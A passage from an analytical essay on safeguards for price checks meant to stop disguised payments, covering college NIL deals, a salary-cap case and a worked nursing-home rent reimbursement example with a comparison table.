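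A vendor that freezes its model and releases a retrained one every quarter could claim that the phrase "continue to learn" does not apply to its models, because no version learns after release. The loop would be the same, so a regulator that accepted this argument would defeat the rule's purpose.

### Do safeguards reopen the loophole?

Supporters of strict enforcement can argue that several of these measures would help the boosters the check is meant to stop, who can use an exemption, a wider range or a published cap to pass more money to players. The evidence of evasion at NIL Go is also stronger than the evidence of drift. Schools face investigations over outside arrangements, but nobody has shown that the clearinghouse has pushed its benchmark away from market prices.

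Ehrlich and colleagues cite allegations that the Los Angeles Clippers basketball team got around its league's salary cap through a company that the team's owner had funded. The company allegedly agreed to pay Kawhi Leonard $28 million for an endorsement job that required no work. A checker without information about the funding might have treated such a company as an ordinary sponsor and used its contract as a comparable.

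The concern also matters politically. According to Front Office Sports (2026), the Senate bill's method of enforcing the limit on schools' payments was the last obstacle to support from the two most powerful college conferences. The new version of the bill added restrictions on outside deals that get around the limit.

This objection is persuasive against exemptions and wider ranges, but much less so against marking comparables, keeping refused prices, blind review and audits, because these do not let any extra deals through. Better records should also make disguised payments easier to find.

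The commission also has defenses other than the price test. It won the $7.5 million Nebraska case on its business-purpose and warehousing rules, without needing the pay model, and those rules would still apply to a deal exempt from the price test. But they don't cover a booster who pays three times the normal price for a genuine advertisement, so a regulator that expects many such deals has good reason to grant few exemptions.

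A cap that is too low can also encourage evasion. If six videos are worth $24,000 to the dealer and the cap is $20,000, the dealer and the player have a reason to hide the other $4,000, even though neither intends it as payment for playing volleyball. Nobody has measured how often this happens. A regulator could look for it by checking whether side payments are more common among parties whose deals it has recently refused.

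### Choosing safeguards for one regulator

The table gives a rough judgment of how each safeguard affects the four channels. "Worse" means that it could strengthen the channel.

| Safeguard | Abandoned deals | Deals cut to the cap | Bargaining towards the cap | Hidden terms | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked comparables, with refused prices kept | Strong | Strong | Weak | None | Fewer usable prices |
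| Random exemptions for single deals | Some | Some | Weak | Some | Inflated deals pass |
| Random exemptions for whole markets | Strong | Strong | Strong | Some | More inflated deals pass |
| Wider range | Strong | Strong | Worse | Some | Inflated deals pass |
| Limits on movement, or older data | Delay | Delay | Delay | None | Benchmark lags the market |
| Appeals with outside evidence | Some | Some | None | None | Staff time and delay |
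| Published caps | Some | None | Worse | None | Loss of privacy |
| Independent audit | Detects | Detects | Detects, with outside prices | Detects some | Fees and access to private data |

Suppose a state agency reimburses nursing homes for their rent. Many homes rent from a company their owner also owns, so the owner could set a high rent and collect the money from the state. The agency therefore caps reimbursement at 20 percent above the average rent that unrelated landlords charge. That average is $8,000 per bed per year, so the cap is $9,600. Homes sign 600 leases each year, 200 of them with unrelated landlords.

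The agency already leaves related landlords out of its comparables, as NIL Go leaves out boosters. Its main problem is that homes have little reason to resist a landlord who asks for $9,600, because the state reimburses their rent up to the cap. If a quarter of unrelated landlords asked for that much and the rest followed the average, the benchmark would rise by 5 percent a year. A wider range would speed this up. Keeping the cap secret would not help for long, since every home that exceeds it learns the figure from its reimbursement. The agency may as well publish the cap and the data behind it, so that homes can challenge mistakes.

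The best remedy is to make some homes bargain with their own money. The agency could choose two of its ten regions at random and, for three years, pay homes with new leases there a flat $8,000 per bed, whatever their rent. A home that found a cheaper lease would keep the difference. Related owners would gain nothing by inflating the rent, so exempting these leases from the price check would not reopen the loophole.

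With 20 unrelated leases per region each year, the agency would have 120 from the two test regions and 480 from the others after three years. If rents have a standard deviation of $2,000, the difference in average rent between the two groups would have a standard error of about $200, small enough to detect a gap of $600. With only two test regions, a building boom in one could distort the result, so the agency should also compare each region with its own earlier rents.

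The agency would update the benchmark once a year and bring in outside reviewers if the benchmark, adjusted for general rent growth, moved more than 10 percent from its starting value. If the benchmark rose 5 percent a year faster than other rents, the review would begin at the second update. Homes that appealed could cite rents at retirement homes whose residents pay their own bills.

Owners would probably respond to the rent cap by raising the management or laundry fees that their homes pay to sister companies. The auditor should therefore examine all payments to related companies and check who owns each supposedly unrelated landlord. Under the flat payment, a 100-bed home in a test region that could find nothing cheaper than $9,000 per bed would lose $100,000 a year, so the agency would need to set aside money for homes with no affordable building nearby.
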